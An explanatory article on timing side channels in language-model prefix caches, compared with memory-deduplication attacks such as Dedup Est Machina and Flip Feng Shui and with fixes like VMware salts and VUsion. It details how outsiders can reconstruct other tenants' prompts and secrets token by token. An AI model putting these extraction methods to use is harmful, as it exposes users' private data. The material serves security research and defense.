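# Deduplication and compression side channels as precedents for prefix-cache leakage in language model services

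## How a prefix cache shares work, and how a saving reveals text

Services that run large language models use prefix caching to avoid repeating work. When two prompts begin with the same text, the computation for that text is the same, so the service does it once, keeps the result and reuses it to answer the later prompt sooner. If the two prompts came from different customers, the second customer can notice the faster response and conclude that someone else recently sent the same opening text.

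Computer systems leaked data in this way well before language models. Cloud hosts merged identical pages of memory, storage services kept one copy of a file that many people uploaded, and web servers compressed repeated text before encrypting it. All of these are forms of content-based sharing, or deduplication, in which the system stores identical data, or does identical work, only once, whoever supplied it. Researchers showed that each could expose other people's data, and engineers then tried various fixes, some of which lasted. These attacks and fixes are directly relevant to prompt caches, which share work by the same principle.

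### From a prompt to stored blocks

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The Gateway API Inference Extension, software that routes requests to model servers, uses an estimate of about four characters per token, a fair rule of thumb for English.

The model then answers in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of its answer. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each of which depends on everything before it. For every token, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values. It compares each new token with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much of each value to take in. Recomputing the keys and values at every step would take time that grows with the square of the sequence length (Pennas, Papaioannou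 and colleagues, 2026, *CacheSolidarity*), so every serious engine stores them in a KV cache. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache's size at roughly one megabyte per token, so a few thousand tokens can fill several gigabytes of a graphics processor's memory.

The tensors for a token depend on that token and all the tokens before it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the two occurrences of "do" in "How do you do?" produce different tensors, while "I enjoy coding" and "I enjoy debugging" produce identical tensors for "I" and "enjoy". An engine can therefore keep the tensors in a prefix cache after a request ends and reuse them for any later prompt that starts with the same tokens.

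The open-source serving engine vLLM documents its own version in *Automatic Prefix Caching*, which gives the following procedure for a new prompt.

1. The engine cuts the prompt's tokens into blocks of a fixed length, counting from the first token. A remainder too short to fill a block gets no key.
2. For each full block it computes a key by hashing together the key of the previous block, the tokens of this block, and any extra values that must also agree, such as the hash of an attached image or a salt that limits who may share.
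3. It looks up the keys in order and stops at the first one it does not find.
4. It reuses the stored tensors for the blocks it found, computes the rest of the prompt, and files each newly filled block under its own key.

Leaving the extra values aside, and writing H for the hash function, the keys are

h₀ = H(tokens of block 0), and hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j) for every later block.

Because each key includes the one before it, a key identifies all the text from the start of the prompt to the end of its block. The same sixteen tokens have different keys in two prompts if the text before them differs, because their tensors differ too. Changing one word at the start therefore changes every key in the prompt. "Help me translate this sentence into English" shares a long opening with the same request for French, but no opening with "Translate this sentence into English".

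An example in vLLM's documentation shows the rounding. Blocks hold four tokens, and the first ten tokens of a new 14-token prompt match an earlier request. The first two blocks match, which covers eight tokens. Only two of the four tokens in the third block match, so it counts as a miss and the engine computes all four. A lookup is a hit if it finds matching content and a miss if it does not, and a block cache has no partial hits.

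The keys must be strong hashes, because if two different blocks had the same key, one customer's request would continue from another customer's tensors. vLLM has used SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, by default since version 0.11. It still offers a faster hash, with a warning that collisions could leak private information.

When a request finishes, vLLM puts its blocks in a queue of free memory, but later requests can still match them until the space is needed. vLLM evicts the last blocks of a request first, because a long exact prefix is less likely to recur than a short one. It also caches blocks that fill up during decoding, so the cache holds the model's answers along with the prompts. This suits conversations, where each new turn repeats everything said so far. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial providers describe retention of about five minutes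 to 24 hours.

An earlier 2026 version of vLLM's configuration reference gave a default block size of 16 tokens, or about 64 characters. By late November 2026 the default in the reference had risen to 64 tokens. The security measurements described here come from engines with 16-token blocks.

Any customer can measure the saving by timing the delay between sending a request and receiving its first output token, known as the time to first token. Sun and Xiao ran the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia L40S, a data-center graphics processor, with no other traffic. A hit on 1,024 tokens saved about 68 milliseconds of prefill, and a hit on 4,096 tokens saved about 300. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) sent a 2,119-token prefix to a model of similar size on a different processor, an A100. The time to first token was 149.6 milliseconds when the cache was cold and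 32.8 milliseconds when it held the prefix.

Pennas and colleagues found that the difference in delay grows with the length of the matching prefix and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster processors. It also becomes harder to detect as the service gets busier, because time spent waiting in the queue makes up most of the delay.

### What a saving gives away

vLLM's documentation calls prefix caching "almost a free lunch", on the ground that it leaves the model's output unchanged. The output is indeed the same. The time is not, and the time depends on what other people have sent.

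The leak has the same structure in memory, storage, compression and prompt caches. When submitted content matches something the system already holds, the system skips some work, which shows up outside the system as a shorter delay, a smaller message or an upload that never takes place. In merged memory, the sign is instead an extra delay when someone later writes to the shared copy. Anyone who can submit chosen content and observe the difference can therefore test a guess about what the system holds. Sun and Xiao draw the same parallel with compression and deduplication, where a saving that the requester can observe is a signal.

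An observable like this, which depends on secret data although nobody designed it for communication, is a side channel. It does harm only when it crosses between trust domains, which are sets of users or processes that may learn about one another's data. A programmer learns nothing new when their first request speeds up their second, but a stranger whose request speeds up because of the programmer's learns something about the programmer's text. Customers who share hardware or software without trusting one another are called tenants. A shared prefix cache can leak information between tenants because its keys, unless something is added to them, depend only on the text and not on which tenant sent it.

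A membership test checks whether a system already holds a given text. For a prompt cache, the tester sends a prompt that starts with the candidate text. A hit means that someone sent this text recently enough for its blocks to still be cached, but it does not reveal who. If the prompt misses, the cache stores it, so a second probe for the same text would hit the tester's own entry.

Timings are noisy, so a test for cached text can err. Its accuracy is usually measured by its advantage, which is the probability that it answers "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability that it answers "cached" when the text is not. A perfect test scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0. Always answering "cached" also scores 0, because both probabilities are then 1. In one set of trials on a busy engine, Sun and Xiao's test answered "cached" in 732 of 733 cases where the text was cached and in 1 of 782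 where it was not, an advantage of about 0.997.

Even a test this good can mislead when few of the candidate texts are in the cache. Allowing for sampling error, Sun and Xiao take the false-alarm rate to be below 0.61 percent. If one candidate in 100 is in the cache, a positive result is right with probability at least 0.62, but if only one in 1,000 is, that lower bound falls to 0.14. A tester with good reason to suspect that a particular text is cached can therefore trust a positive result far more than one who is trying many unlikely texts.

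The size of the saving also limits the advantage. At the rate measured on the L40S, a hit on a single block of 16 tokens saves about one millisecond, which is much smaller than ordinary variation. A rule that used only the probe's own time to first token reached an advantage of 0.07 on such a hit. But requests queued behind the probe also finish sooner, and Sun and Xiao reached 0.987 on the same hit by timing those. The fading that Pennas and colleagues saw under load was also in the probe's own delay.

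Membership may seem a modest thing to learn, but it limits everything else an outsider can learn from the cache. Sun and Xiao prove this for a service that reads the content of prompts only through cache lookups. Let the secret be one of several candidates of equal length, differing from one another in at most d stretches that line up with block boundaries, and let ε be the greatest advantage that any membership test has on any one stretch. Then the probability of guessing the secret is at most

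p + (1 − p) × 2dε,

where p is the chance that the best blind guess is right. The argument moves from one candidate to another by replacing a stretch at a time with fresh random text and then with the other candidate's text. Each of these 2d replacements can change what the outsider sees by at most ε. With one stretch, an advantage of 0.01 and a blind chance of one in 10,000, the bound is about 2 percent. The result does not run the other way. A strong membership test does not by itself extract an unknown text, which takes many tests and a secret that stays in the cache throughout.

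### How much has to match at once

The number of tests needed to extract text depends mainly on one design parameter, the match unit, which is the smallest piece of data that must match in full before any saving appears.

A secret has n symbols, each from an alphabet of A. If the match unit is one symbol, the attacker can try each possible first symbol until one produces a saving, keep it, and move on to the second, so the whole secret takes at most n × A guesses. If the whole secret must match at once, a guess with 31 of 32 symbols correct looks the same as a guess with none correct. A failed guess doesn't show which symbols were right, so the attacker may need as many as Aⁿ guesses. In general, if m symbols must match together and m divides n, the attacker needs at most (n/m) × Aᵐ guesses. For a fixed match unit, this bound grows linearly with the length of the secret, but it grows exponentially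 as the match unit gets larger.

The difference is clear for a random key of 32 hexadecimal characters, a common form for access tokens, where n is 32 and A is 16.

| Characters that must match together | Most guesses needed | Time at 1,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | half a second |
| 2 | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 524,288 | 9 minutes |
| 8 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 199 days |
| 16 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | over a billion years |
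| 32 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁸ years |

The secret is equally random in every row. Even if nobody could guess the whole key at once, an attacker can recover it in 512 tries when the system confirms each character separately.

In a prompt cache, the symbols are tokens. Addagada uses a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, so an unknown block of 16 tokens has about 10⁸³ possible contents. If the cache confirmed one token at a time, an attacker would need at most 2.4 million guesses to recover the block, and far fewer in practice, because ordinary language makes most continuations unlikely. Some engines come close to this. SGLang, another open-source engine, stores its entries in a radix tree, which branches wherever two prompts diverge, so a match can end at any token. Wu and colleagues rebuilt other users' prompts on SGLang one token at a time. In vLLM's current configuration, operators can set the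 "prefix match unit", the finest boundary at which a hit can end, to be smaller than the block in which the engine stores tensors. A smaller unit yields more hits but, by the formula above, also reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs.

The exponent counts only the symbols the attacker does not know. If a prompt opens with 14 familiar tokens and the secret starts at the fifteenth, the first block of 16 contains only two unknown tokens and has about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ possible contents, compared with 10⁸³ if all 16 were unknown. Applications that build prompts from a template reduce the number much further. Addagada's example is a request to show the transactions for a given account in a given month. An outsider who uses the same application knows every word except the fields. An eight-digit account number leaves 10⁸ possibilities whatever the block size, and 10⁴ to 10⁶ if the digits that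 identify the branch are known. Someone who already has a particular account number in mind can check with one request whether anybody has just looked it up.

Addagada's conclusion that larger blocks offer no protection in such deployments holds as long as the attacker can fill in the rest of the block. If the customer's free-text question follows the account number within the same 64 tokens, the attacker has to guess the question as well, so a longer block does help. A designer can hardly rely on this, since it depends on where the block boundary falls in each prompt.

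False alarms also make trawling harder than the counts alone suggest. At Sun and Xiao's rate of one error in 782, a sweep through all 10⁸ account numbers would wrongly flag about 128,000 that nobody had sent. The attacker could not simply test those again, because the first sweep would have put them in the cache. A sweep through 10⁴ numbers would wrongly flag about 13.

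## Merged memory pages and the slow write that exposes them

A server in a data center usually runs many virtual machines, each with its own operating system, under a control program called a hypervisor. If ten customers run the same version of Linux, the server's memory holds ten copies of much of that system. Page merging removes the extra copies. Like a prefix cache, it leaves every program's results unchanged and affects only how long some operations take.

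### How a system merges pages and separates them again

Operating systems manage memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. Programs use virtual addresses, which the operating system translates into physical locations using tables it keeps for each program. Entries in two programs' tables can point to the same physical page, so both programs can use one stored copy. Page merging uses this in four steps.

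1. A scanner runs in the background and looks for pages with identical content, whoever owns them.
2. When a quick check, such as a checksum, suggests a match, the scanner compares the two pages byte by byte.
3. It points both owners' tables at one of the pages, marks that page read-only and frees the other.
4. When either owner writes to the page, the processor refuses, because the page is read-only, and passes control to the operating system or hypervisor. That software copies all 4,096 bytes to a free page, points the writer's table at the copy and lets the write go ahead.

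The last step, called copy-on-write, keeps one tenant's changes out of another tenant's memory, and its only visible effect on either program is a delay.

Linux calls its version kernel same-page merging. According to *CAIN* (Barresi, Razavi and colleagues, 2015), it keeps merged pages in one search tree and candidates for merging in another. A page becomes a candidate only if it has not changed since the scanner last read it, and the scanner discards all candidates after each full pass. At 100 pages every 200 milliseconds, it reads 500 pages a second, so a pass over two virtual machines with four gigabytes each takes up to 70 minutes. Windows introduced its version, page combining, in Windows 8.1. *Remote Memory-Deduplication Attacks* (Schwarzl, Kraft and colleagues, 2021) puts the interval between its scans at about 15 minutes. VMware's hypervisor ESXi has a similar feature, transparent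 page sharing, which looks for duplicates when the processor is idle.

Each system matches only whole pages, so two pages that differ in one byte stay separate. Two copies of the same text also stay separate if they start at different positions within their pages.

Copying a page and changing the tables takes several microseconds or more, while an ordinary write takes well under one on most machines researchers have tested. This difference lets an attacker who has a program or virtual machine on the same physical computer as the victim run a membership test. The attacker fills a page with the content to look for, leaves it alone until the scanner has passed, then writes one byte and times the write. A slow write means that some other page on the computer had exactly that content.

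An attacker calibrates the test by timing writes to two reference pages. One is full of zeros. Such pages are so common that the scanner always merges them, so writing to one shows how long a slow write takes. The other holds random data that matches no other page, so writing to it shows how long a normal write takes. Writing to a merged page also undoes the merge, so the attacker gets only one reading per page each time they wait for the scanner.

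### Detecting programs and operating systems next door

Suzaki, Iijima and colleagues (2011), in *Memory Deduplication as a Threat to the Guest OS*, ran the test between virtual machines on a quad-core computer with four gigabytes of memory and Linux's page merging switched on. They targeted programs that many servers run. For sshd, which accepts remote logins, they split the program file into its 107 full pages, loaded these into the attacker's machine, started sshd in the victim's machine and waited five minutes. The average write to those pages took 0.45 microseconds before sshd started and 7.50 afterwards. For the web server Apache, with 89 pages, the average rose from 0.53 to 7.56. Writes to random pages stayed below one microsecond and writes to zero-filled pages above six, so a threshold of five microseconds separated them.

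Timings of single pages were less reliable than the averages. After sshd had started, writes to six of its pages still took less than a microsecond, perhaps because the scanner had not reached them or the victim had not loaded them. A few other writes took 16 or 23 microseconds for reasons unrelated to the target. Such errors matter little when a program has a hundred pages, since the attacker gets a hundred readings, but they matter more when a program is small. On Windows XP, Internet Explorer 6 had only 22 pages, and 14 of them were already in memory before anyone opened it. Its average write time rose from 5.68 to 7.00 microseconds when it was opened, and repeated attempts gave unstable results. The average for Firefox, which had 222 pages, rose from 1.92 to 7.68 microseconds.

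Suzaki and colleagues also detected whether the victim had opened a certain web page by looking for the Google logo, which Firefox keeps in memory after displaying it. The test worked only when Firefox's page cache was on, and it did not require intercepting network traffic. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, because the browser has to decrypt the image before displaying it.

A slow write shows that the content exists somewhere on the computer, but with more than two virtual machines it does not show in which one. It also does not prove that a program is running, because operating systems keep files in memory after a program ends and after somebody copies them. The attacker's own machine can cause a false match, because opening the target file leaves a second copy in its file cache. Suzaki and colleagues avoided this by storing the file compressed and unpacking it directly into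 the test pages. They also suggested that a cloud administrator could use the test to look for prohibited software without entering a customer's machine.

In *Non-interactive OS Fingerprinting through Memory De-duplication Technique in Virtual Machines*, Owens and Wang (2011) used thousands of pages at a time to identify the victim's operating system on VMware ESXi. Intruders want this information because it tells them which known flaws to try, and the usual ways of getting it send network traffic that the victim can detect. Owens and Wang dumped the memory of various Linux and Windows versions. For each version, they kept as a signature the pages that appeared in every installation of it and in no other version. The signatures ranged from 3,325 pages for one release of Windows XP to 23,977 for the 64-bit Windows 7. Pages common to different versions were useless even in large numbers, such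 as the 59,238 pages of zeros in one Windows XP dump.

Their attacking machine ran Windows 95, which uses little memory and which few potential victims would be running. It loaded the signatures of six systems, slept for about four hours, and then read every page before writing to it. The read was meant to catch pages that the hypervisor had moved to disk. Such a page comes back as a new private copy, so a write to it would be fast whatever the victim was running.

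When the victim was idle and running Windows Server 2008, writes to the matching signature took about three times as long as writes to the others. The ratio was four to eight when the victim ran encryption programs and two to three under moderate demand for memory. When a stress test loaded both the processor and the memory, the signatures became indistinguishable. Owens and Wang averaged five runs for each point and had only one victim on the server, so their results are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a crowded machine. Their clock had a resolution of one millisecond, far too coarse to time one write, but it could measure the combined delay from thousands of pages, which ranged from several to several tens of milliseconds.

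### Running the test from a web page

The attacks described so far required the attacker to run software in a virtual machine beside the victim's. Daniel Gruss, David Bidner and Stefan Mangard removed that requirement in 2015 with a JavaScript attack that only required the victim to visit a web page and leave it open. Their paper is a chapter of Gruss's thesis, *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017).

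A script in a browser can carry out the attack without reading other programs' memory or choosing physical addresses. Firefox and Chrome placed large arrays at the start of a memory page, so a script could set every byte of a page by filling an array. The browsers did the same with images and style sheets, so a page taken from an image file matched the image in the victim's memory. The script couldn't know when the scanner would run, so it kept writing the same value to the same place and timed each write. These writes did not stop the page from merging because they never changed its content.

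Gruss and colleagues measured the error rate on a 14-megabyte image (3,584 pages). On a Linux server, the script detected every merged page, even when the browser under attack ran in a different virtual machine. It wrongly reported 0.3 percent of unmerged pages as merged when the server was quiet and 1.1 percent when it was busy. The advantage of a one-page test was therefore about 0.997 on the quiet server and 0.989 on the busy one. On Windows 8.1, the false-alarm rate stayed under 2 percent. On an Android phone, up to 0.8 percent of unmerged pages looked merged and up to 0.5 percent of merged pages looked unmerged.

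They then took images or style sheets from the ten most-visited websites, at least 24 kilobytes from each, and could tell which sites the user had open. They had to wait about three minutes on the Linux server, 15 on Windows and 45 on the phone. In Chrome on Windows, the script timed 150 writes together because the clock counted only whole milliseconds, much as Owens and Wang had done with their signatures.

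If the attacker doesn't know where in a page the victim's data starts, they can try every position. An attacker who knows 8,192 consecutive bytes of the target can cut 4,096 different pages out of them, one for each possible starting point, and one of these will match. Together, the pages take up 16 megabytes of memory. Gruss and colleagues used this to argue that a browser gains little by shifting its images by a random amount.

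### Guessing a random address

In all of these attacks, the attacker looks for content they already have, such as a program file or a logo. Barresi and colleagues used the same test to find a value the attacker did not know.

They targeted address-space layout randomization, a defense that loads programs and libraries at random addresses. An intruder who exploits a memory bug often wants to make the victim's program jump to code already in memory, and randomization hides where that code is. It had not hindered the earlier attacks because it moves whole pages and leaves the content of most of them unchanged. A few pages, however, contain the random address itself. On Windows, the first page of a loaded library is the same on every machine with that version, except for one field that holds the address where Windows loaded the library.

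For the system library ntdll.dll on 64-bit Windows Server 2012, that field could take 2¹⁹ (524,288) values. Only 19 bits of the 4,096-byte page are unknown, so one page for each possible value fits into two gigabytes. The attacker fills memory with all these versions, waits for a scan and looks for slow writes. Windows picks the address once per boot and uses it in all processes, so one result applies to every program on the victim's machine.

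The attack ran on a 32-core server with 32 gigabytes of memory and Linux's standard hypervisor. The attacker's program compared the time each write took with the times for the pages on either side. In one example, writing to a merged page took 2,667 processor cycles, while writing to its neighbors took 31.5 on average. The first round tested half a million guesses and left 6,179 candidates, only one of them correct, because about 1.2 percent of the guesses were false alarms. The attacker then filled memory with the remaining candidates, separated by random pages, and waited again. Seven candidates survived the second round, and only the correct address survived the third. Each round took 96 minutes, for a total of 288.

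Repeating a test is hard in a prompt cache because the cache keeps the first probe, whereas in merged memory the attacker controls the test pages and can clear them between rounds.

With the scanner set to run every 20 milliseconds, the attack took 36 minutes whether the victim's web server was idle or handling as many requests as the test could send. Against six Windows victims on one server, the attack took 384 minutes and returned all six addresses, but it did not show which address belonged to which machine. Barresi and colleagues did not run the full attack on 64-bit Linux, where the address has 28 random bits, but they estimated that it would take 17.4 days with 4 gigabytes of memory and 4.35 days with 16. An attacker would have to test the guesses in batches because all of them together would need a terabyte.

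Other researchers used the same approach on more targets. Schwarzl and colleagues list a break of kernel address randomization on VMware ESXi, faster methods of recognizing software in neighboring machines, and covert channels, in which two cooperating programs that are not allowed to communicate send each other bits by creating matching pages or leaving them different.

### Making the unknown part small

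The attack on Windows addresses depended on a page that happened to hold a single random field among thousands of predictable bytes. A password or an encryption key seldom sits in such a page. In 2016, Erik Bosman, Kaveh Razavi, Herbert Bos and Cristiano Giuffrida showed how to produce one deliberately, in an attack called Dedup Est Machina. The abstract of their paper, on the Pwnie Awards' page *The 2016 Pwnie Winner For Most Innovative Research* (2016), describes the earlier technique as a single-bit side channel, which reveals only whether a page exists. Their method used that one bit to read unknown data.

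Programs often store an outsider's input directly next to private data. If the input starts at the beginning of a page, its length determines where the private data begins. Costi, Johannesmeyer and colleagues later reused the technique of shifting private data this way in *On the Effectiveness of Same-Domain Memory Deduplication* (2022), and they call it alignment probing.

Suppose a program holds a secret of 32 random bytes and places it right after whatever an attacker sends. The attacker sends 4,095 bytes, all the letter A. These fill all but the last byte of a page, so the first byte of the secret lands there and the other 31 fall into the next page. *Dedup Est Machina Returns*, a project page by VUSec, the same Amsterdam research group, uses these sizes as its example. Because the attacker knows the other 4,095 bytes of the page, 256 test pages are enough, each with 4,095 As and a different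 last byte. After the scanner has passed, the attacker writes to each test page. One write is slow, and the last byte of that page is the first byte of the secret.

Next the attacker sends 4,094 As. The page now ends with the first two bytes of the secret, and the attacker already knows the first. The attacker finds the second byte with another 256 test pages, each made of 4,094 As, the known byte and one guess. After 32 rounds the attacker has the whole secret, using at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses. Guessing all 32 bytes at once would take up to 256³² guesses, or about 10⁷⁷.

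The scanner always compared whole 4,096-byte pages. The number of guesses fell only because the attacker chose how much of the page was unknown, which reduced m in the formula for the number of guesses from 32 to 1. An attacker may therefore be able to undo the protection of a large match unit if their text and the secret can end up in the same unit.

Time becomes the main constraint, since each round has to wait for a scan. At one scan every 15 minutes, 32 rounds take eight hours. Each round's 256 test pages occupy only one megabyte, so an attacker with more memory can go faster by guessing two bytes at a time. That requires 65,536 pages, or 256 megabytes, per round, but only 16 rounds, which take four hours. Guessing three bytes at a time would need 64 gigabytes.

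Errors also matter more here than when the attacker looks for a whole program, because the answer depends on a single page. On Windows 10, Costi and colleagues measured a wide gap, with normal writes averaging 6.3 microseconds and writes to merged pages averaging 61. But if 2 percent of unmerged pages looked merged, the upper limit that Gruss and colleagues found on Windows, about five of the 255 wrong guesses in each round would look right. The attacker can't average out these errors by making several copies of each guess, because the copies would merge with one another. Changing the filler avoids this problem. If the program stores the secret three times, behind As, Bs and Cs, the attacker can test each guess against all three. If the tests are independent and each has a 2 percent error rate, a wrong guess passes all three once in 125,000 times.

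Many programs do not meet the method's requirements. The outsider's input and the secret must be adjacent in memory, and the program must accept input of varying length without moving the secret to a fixed position. The secret must keep the same value while the program repeatedly stores it at new positions. Each page must also stay unchanged until the scanner reaches it, which rules out memory that the program constantly rewrites.

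Some secrets, such as many pointers (stored memory addresses), cannot be moved relative to the page. For these the attack used what Costi and colleagues call a birthday heap spray. The attacker makes the browser create many objects, each with its own address and its own page containing that address, so a guess succeeds if it matches any of those pages. With N possible values, t targets and g guesses, the expected number of matches is t × g / N. If an address could take 2³² values, 65,536 targets and 65,536 guesses would give one match on average and take up 512 megabytes. A search for one particular address would need billions of pages. The name comes from the birthday problem, in which a fairly small group is likely to include two people with the same birthday.

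Bosman and colleagues ran all of this in JavaScript in Microsoft's Edge browser on Windows 10. A conference abstract published by the Chaos Computer Club lists code pointers, heap pointers and password hashes among the data they recovered. They used the pointers in a second stage based on Rowhammer, a defect of memory chips in which rapid, repeated reading of one row of cells can flip bits in neighboring rows. Together, the two stages gave a web page control of the browser. VUSec's *Dedup Est Machina* stresses that the attack needed no software bug. Microsoft responded by turning off page combining by default, then later partly reversed that decision.

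### Sharing a page without writing to it

In all of these attacks, the attacker detects a merged page because writing to it is slow, but that write also ends the sharing. An attacker who does not write to the page shares it with the victim until the victim writes to it. Researchers found two uses for this continued sharing, neither of which depends on copy-on-write timing.

One of them, Flush+Reload, detects when the victim reads from a shared page. Processors keep recently used memory in a small, fast cache, in lines of 64 bytes on most machines. As described in Gruss's thesis, the attacker removes a line of the shared page from the cache, waits a moment and then reads the line again. If the read is fast, another program has loaded the line in the meantime. Reading does not separate the merged pages, so the attacker can repeat this many times without waiting for another scan. The attack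 needs shared physical memory, which two virtual machines normally do not have, but page merging creates it.

Irazoqui, Inci and colleagues used this combination in 2014 to recover keys of AES, the standard encryption cipher, as Barresi and colleagues recount. Many AES programs then used lookup tables stored in a cryptographic library. If both machines loaded the same library, the scanner merged the pages that held the tables. In its first step, such a program combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key and uses the result as a position in a table of 256 entries. Each entry takes four bytes, so 16 of them share a cache line, and the line that the victim loads reveals four of the eight bits of the position. An attacker who knows the message can then work out four bits of the key byte. Over many encryptions this yields half of a 128-bit key, and later steps of the cipher can reveal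 the rest in a similar way.

That attack recovered the key from the order in which the victim read public tables. The key was never on a shared page, and merging alone revealed only that the victim had the library.

Flip Feng Shui, published in 2016 by Razavi and others, used shared pages to change the victim's data. It relies on Rowhammer, which on its own damages whatever data is next to the hammered row. Merging lets the attacker choose that data. The attacker first searches their own memory for a page where hammering flips a bit at a useful position. They fill that page with an exact copy of one of the victim's pages and wait for the scanner to merge the two. If the scanner keeps the attacker's page and frees the victim's, the victim's data is now stored in the vulnerable page. The attacker then hammers the neighboring rows and the bit flips. Because no program has written to the page,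 the processor detects no forbidden write, copy-on-write never starts, and the victim keeps reading the altered page.

The attack needs a page that the attacker can reproduce and in which a one-bit change is harmful. RSA public keys fit well because they are not secret, and a server that accepts logins by key keeps a list of the ones it trusts. An RSA key is secure because it contains a large number, the product of two primes, that nobody can feasibly factor. Flipping one bit produces a different number, which often has small factors and which the attacker may be able to factor completely. The attacker can then compute a private key that matches the altered public key and log in. According to the Chaos Computer Club abstract, Flip Feng Shui compromised the login server of a neighboring virtual machine in less than ten minutes in 84 percent of cases.

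## How memory sharing was confined, and what the boundary missed

The attacks between virtual machines worked because the scanner merged identical pages no matter who owned them. Most vendors responded by limiting merging to pages with the same owner. VMware did this with a salt, a value that must match along with the content before two virtual machines can share a page.

### VMware's salt

In October 2014 VMware released patches for ESXi 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 that let administrators assign a salt to each virtual machine. With salting on, the hypervisor merges two pages only if their contents are identical and their machines have the same salt. Later updates to those versions, and all releases since ESXi 6.0, give every machine a different salt by default, so pages merge only within a machine.

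VMware's *Security considerations and disallowing inter-Virtual Machine Transparent Page Sharing* attributes the change to papers in which researchers used Flush+Reload to recover AES keys from a neighboring virtual machine. VMware called the leak "impractical in a real world deployment" because the researchers had used a tightly controlled system with a non-standard configuration, but it changed the default as a precaution. The notice covers only the cache attack and leaves out slow writes, which Owens and Wang had used on ESXi three years earlier. The precaution proved sensible in 2021, when, as Schwarzl and colleagues recount, Kim and others used page merging to break kernel address randomization across virtual machines on ESXi in 12 minutes. Separate salts would have prevented that attack.

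VMware's *Additional Transparent Page Sharing management capabilities and new default settings*, updated in February 2025, describes the three values of Mem.ShareForceSalting, the setting that controls how a host applies salts.

- 0: the hypervisor ignores salts, and all machines on the host can share pages, as they did before the change.
- 1: a machine uses the salt in its configuration file. Machines without one all get the salt 0, so they share with one another.
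- 2: a machine uses the salt in its configuration file. A machine without one uses its own unique identifier, or a random value if it has no identifier, so it shares with no other machine.

The VMware documentation for vSphere 8.0 lists 2 as the default. If an administrator does nothing, a setting of 1 lets the machines share memory with each other, while 2 prevents it.

Administrators can still allow sharing between machines that trust each other, such as a company's own web servers, by giving them the same salt. All the attacks described earlier remain possible inside the group. An outsider's test page never merges with the group's pages, so a membership test based on merging gives the outsider no advantage. Knowing another machine's salt doesn't help a tenant, because the salt is set in the machine's configuration on the host, not from inside the machine.

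VMware warned that restricting sharing could reduce free memory, and that the hypervisor might then have to reclaim memory from running machines or move it to disk. It advised customers to check how heavily they relied on sharing before installing the updates. VMware noted that hosts running many virtual desktops can fit more machines when sharing is on, so the change would affect those hosts most.

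Salts don't affect page sharing in Instant Clone, a VMware feature that starts a new virtual machine as a copy of a running one. When the hypervisor creates the copy, it sets it up to share physical pages with its source, without searching for matching content.

### Windows and Linux

Microsoft's *Memory Combining in Windows 8 and Windows Server 2012* describes page combining as on by default in Windows 8 and off in Windows Server 2012, although Schwarzl and colleagues date the feature to Windows 8.1. VUSec reports that Microsoft disabled page combining through a security update after Dedup Est Machina. Microsoft's bulletin for that update (2016) mentions only a correction in how the kernel handles "certain page fault system calls", so an administrator who read it would not have learned that page combining was involved. VUSec also reports that some cloud providers disabled memory deduplication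 in 2016 in response to Flip Feng Shui.

Microsoft later turned page combining back on with a restriction. From version 1903 of Windows 10, as Costi and colleagues describe, the scanner merges pages only within a security domain. Two processes can belong to the same domain if each effectively has full control over the other and neither has asked for its own domain. A new process joins the domain of the process that started it, unless it runs with different credentials. A background service also looks for domains it can safely combine, so that more pages can be merged.

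Microsoft's current programming reference, *PROCESS_MITIGATION_SIDE_CHANNEL_ISOLATION_POLICY*, documents two ways to restrict page combining further. A process can ask for its own security domain, or it can opt out of combining altogether, except for pages containing only zeros or only ones. Neither choice can be reversed while the process runs.

Costi and colleagues tested the restriction by timing writes to matching pages. When two processes shared a domain, a write to a merged page took 67.56 microseconds on average, against 13.56 for a normal write. When the processes were in different domains, writes took 11.45 microseconds, so Windows had not merged the pages.

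According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Samepage Merging*, Linux's memory-merging scanner considers only memory that an application has marked as mergeable, and it does not run until an administrator starts it. It merges only private memory, never the cache of files read from disk. The restriction to private memory gives virtual machines little protection, because all of a guest's memory, including its file cache, is private memory of a process on the host. Linux's standard hypervisor marks guest memory as mergeable by default, and Schwarzl and colleagues found that Ubuntu 20.04 started the scanner once they installed the hypervisor software.

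Marking memory as mergeable does not limit who shares it. Once the scanner is running, pages marked by different customers' machines can merge. Linux has no equivalent of VMware's salt or the Windows security domain.

| System | Default | Who can share | Default scanning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware ESXi | On within each virtual machine | Machines with the same salt | Each machine within 60 minutes |
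| Windows | On in Windows 10 Home and Professional (2021 tests) | Processes in one security domain | About every 15 minutes |
| Linux | Off in the kernel, on in some distributions that run virtual machines | All memory marked as mergeable | 100 pages every 20 milliseconds; every 200 on Ubuntu 20.04 |

The ESXi and Linux settings come from documentation current in 2025 and 2026, and Microsoft's current reference still describes memory combining as limited to one security domain. The Linux kernel documentation describes its scanning values as "chosen for demonstration purposes", and operators often raise them, which also speeds up attacks.

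### Making merged and unmerged pages behave alike

Salts and security domains control which pages can merge. VUsion, a modified Linux kernel, leaves merging unrestricted but removes the difference in behavior between merged and unmerged pages, which attackers could use to detect merging. Oliverio, Razavi and colleagues designed it to stop attacks that write to merged pages as well as attacks that only read them (*Secure Page Fusion with VUsion*, 2017).

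VUsion removes all access permissions from every page that it considers for merging, whether or not it finds a duplicate. When a program next reads or writes the page, the processor hands control to the kernel, which makes a new copy for that program. Unmerged pages go through the same steps as merged ones, so the attacker sees the same delay for both. Flush+Reload also fails, because any read of a shared page gives the reader a private copy, so the attacker never reads the same physical memory as the victim. VUsion also picks the location of each new page at random from a large pool, so that a Rowhammer attacker cannot steer the victim's data into a page with a known defect.

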